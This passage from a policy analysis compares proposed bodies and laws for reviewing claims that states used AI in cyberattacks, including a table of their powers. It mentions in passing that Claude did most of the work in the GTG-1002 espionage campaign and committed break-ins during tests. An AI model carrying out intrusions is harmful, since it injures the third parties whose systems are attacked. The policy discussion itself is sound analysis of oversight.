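Several proposals would put some of this work under outside control or at least connect it to other evidence. Eichensehr compares older plans for an international attribution body, including one RAND researchers published in 2017. More recently, Hersman has proposed an AI Threat Fusion Center, and Egan and Nie have proposed an AI Security Review Board. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* calls for an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange. *The strongest AI bills yet*, which the news site Transformer published in December 2026, describes three proposals in Congress, none of which is law.

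| Proposal or law | Who would see the evidence | Who would decide | What it could compel | Does it cover attribution to states? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's attribution consortium | Technical, legal and policy experts from outside government | The experts | Nothing | Yes, as its main purpose |
| AI Threat Fusion Center | Government and company staff with security clearances | Government and companies jointly | Nothing; companies would volunteer | It would analyse threats but not judge public accusations |
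| Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange | A public-interest body | Not specified | Nothing specified | Not addressed |
| AI Security Review Board | Members from government, industry and civil society | The board | Evidence, by subpoena | Not its stated purpose |
| California and New York incident laws | State officials | State officials | Reports of very serious incidents | No |
| EU AI Act | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | The same authorities | Reports of serious incidents, and further information | No |
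| FRONTIER Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The regulator | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards | No |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The regulator | Approval before an advanced model's release | No |
| SAFE AI Act | The regulator and government evaluators inside companies | The regulator | Access for evaluators; limits on how fast capabilities grow | No |

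RAND's proposed consortium fits the problem best because it would decide who carried out an attack. Eichensehr describes it as drawing experts from security companies, universities and research organisations in many countries. RAND excluded governments because states might withhold evidence, try to shape the findings, or steer investigators away from their own operations. In the Malaysian case, the consortium could be the outside reviewer that Anthropic and BBS lack.

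But the consortium could not make anyone cooperate, so Anthropic could decline to show it the records. Some of its experts might also come from Anthropic's competitors. Eichensehr has broader doubts about relying on a single body. Such a body would need the trust of countries such as China, which has repeatedly suggested that attribution is nearly impossible. It would also have a limited budget and would sometimes lack intelligence that only governments can provide. Eichensehr therefore wants any such body to work alongside the existing accusers.

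Eichensehr also compares two plans that involve governments. Microsoft, which paid for the RAND study, had suggested a body of government and private experts modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would include at least the permanent members of the UN Security Council, so Russia and China would have seats. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, had proposed a council of states that would let an accused government present evidence in its defence and could rule on damages. This would give states real redress, but a private company such as BBS would still have nowhere to seek it.

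Hersman's fusion center would help companies and intelligence agencies learn from each other. It would start with the misuse of AI for biological weapons, where the most useful intelligence is often classified. Companies would supply suspicious patterns of use and high-risk prompts, but no identifiable user logs. Hersman would keep the center out of law enforcement and foreign intelligence collection, and prevent regulators from using the shared data to punish companies.

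These limits protect users, but they also make the center poorly suited to checking accusations, since the withheld logs may contain the evidence linking an account to a state. Nearly everyone with a clearance would be an American citizen. If a company named a foreign government after receiving classified help from the center, outsiders would find it even harder to tell whether the accusation came from the company or the US government.

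The proposed exchange is meant to help detect an attacker who divides work among several companies' models. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each contributed the two clues they had seen, an analyst could combine all six. The exchange would also collect signals from cloud providers and other firms that run the infrastructure for AI agents. The proposal covers how to collect better evidence, but not who may name a state or how an accused party could respond. A shared database can also spread a false suspicion to every member at once, so it would need a reliable way to remove mistakes.

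Egan and Nie's board would have the strongest power to obtain evidence about a particular incident. They modelled it on the Cyber Safety Review Board, in which federal officials and company experts investigated major incidents from 2022 until the Trump administration dissolved it in early 2025. Its investigation of a Chinese break-in at Microsoft exposed a "cascade" of avoidable errors by the company. Its members worked part-time and could not issue subpoenas. The new board would have full-time staff and subpoena power, and would publish its findings.

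Egan and Nie want the board to establish what part AI played in an attack. It could, for example, demand the records behind Anthropic's estimate that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work in GTG-1002. Congress could extend the board's remit to cover whether the evidence supported blaming China. Such a finding would persuade some people in the United States, because the board would have seen the records, but fewer in China, because some of the board's members would come from the American government.

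Laws on incident reporting have much narrower aims. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act generally gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office. New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. California's definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers some thefts of model weights and losses of control, but generally only if someone dies or is injured. Nothing Anthropic disclosed about GTG-1002 suggests harm on that scale.

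The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruption of critical infrastructure. A spying campaign that caused a long blackout might qualify, while one that a company stopped early probably would not. Neither the American state laws nor the AI Act sets a standard of evidence for accusing a government.

Each of the three bills in Congress would create a regulator to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. As Transformer describes them, none addresses how companies attribute operations to states. The SAFE AI Act comes closest because it would place government evaluators inside the companies. They might work near the people who investigate foreign spies, but Congress would have to give them authority to examine those investigations. Most of the act's measures would take 18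 months to start. The act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That could help victims of break-ins like those Claude committed during tests, but a company or official wrongly accused by an AI company would still have to rely on defamation law.
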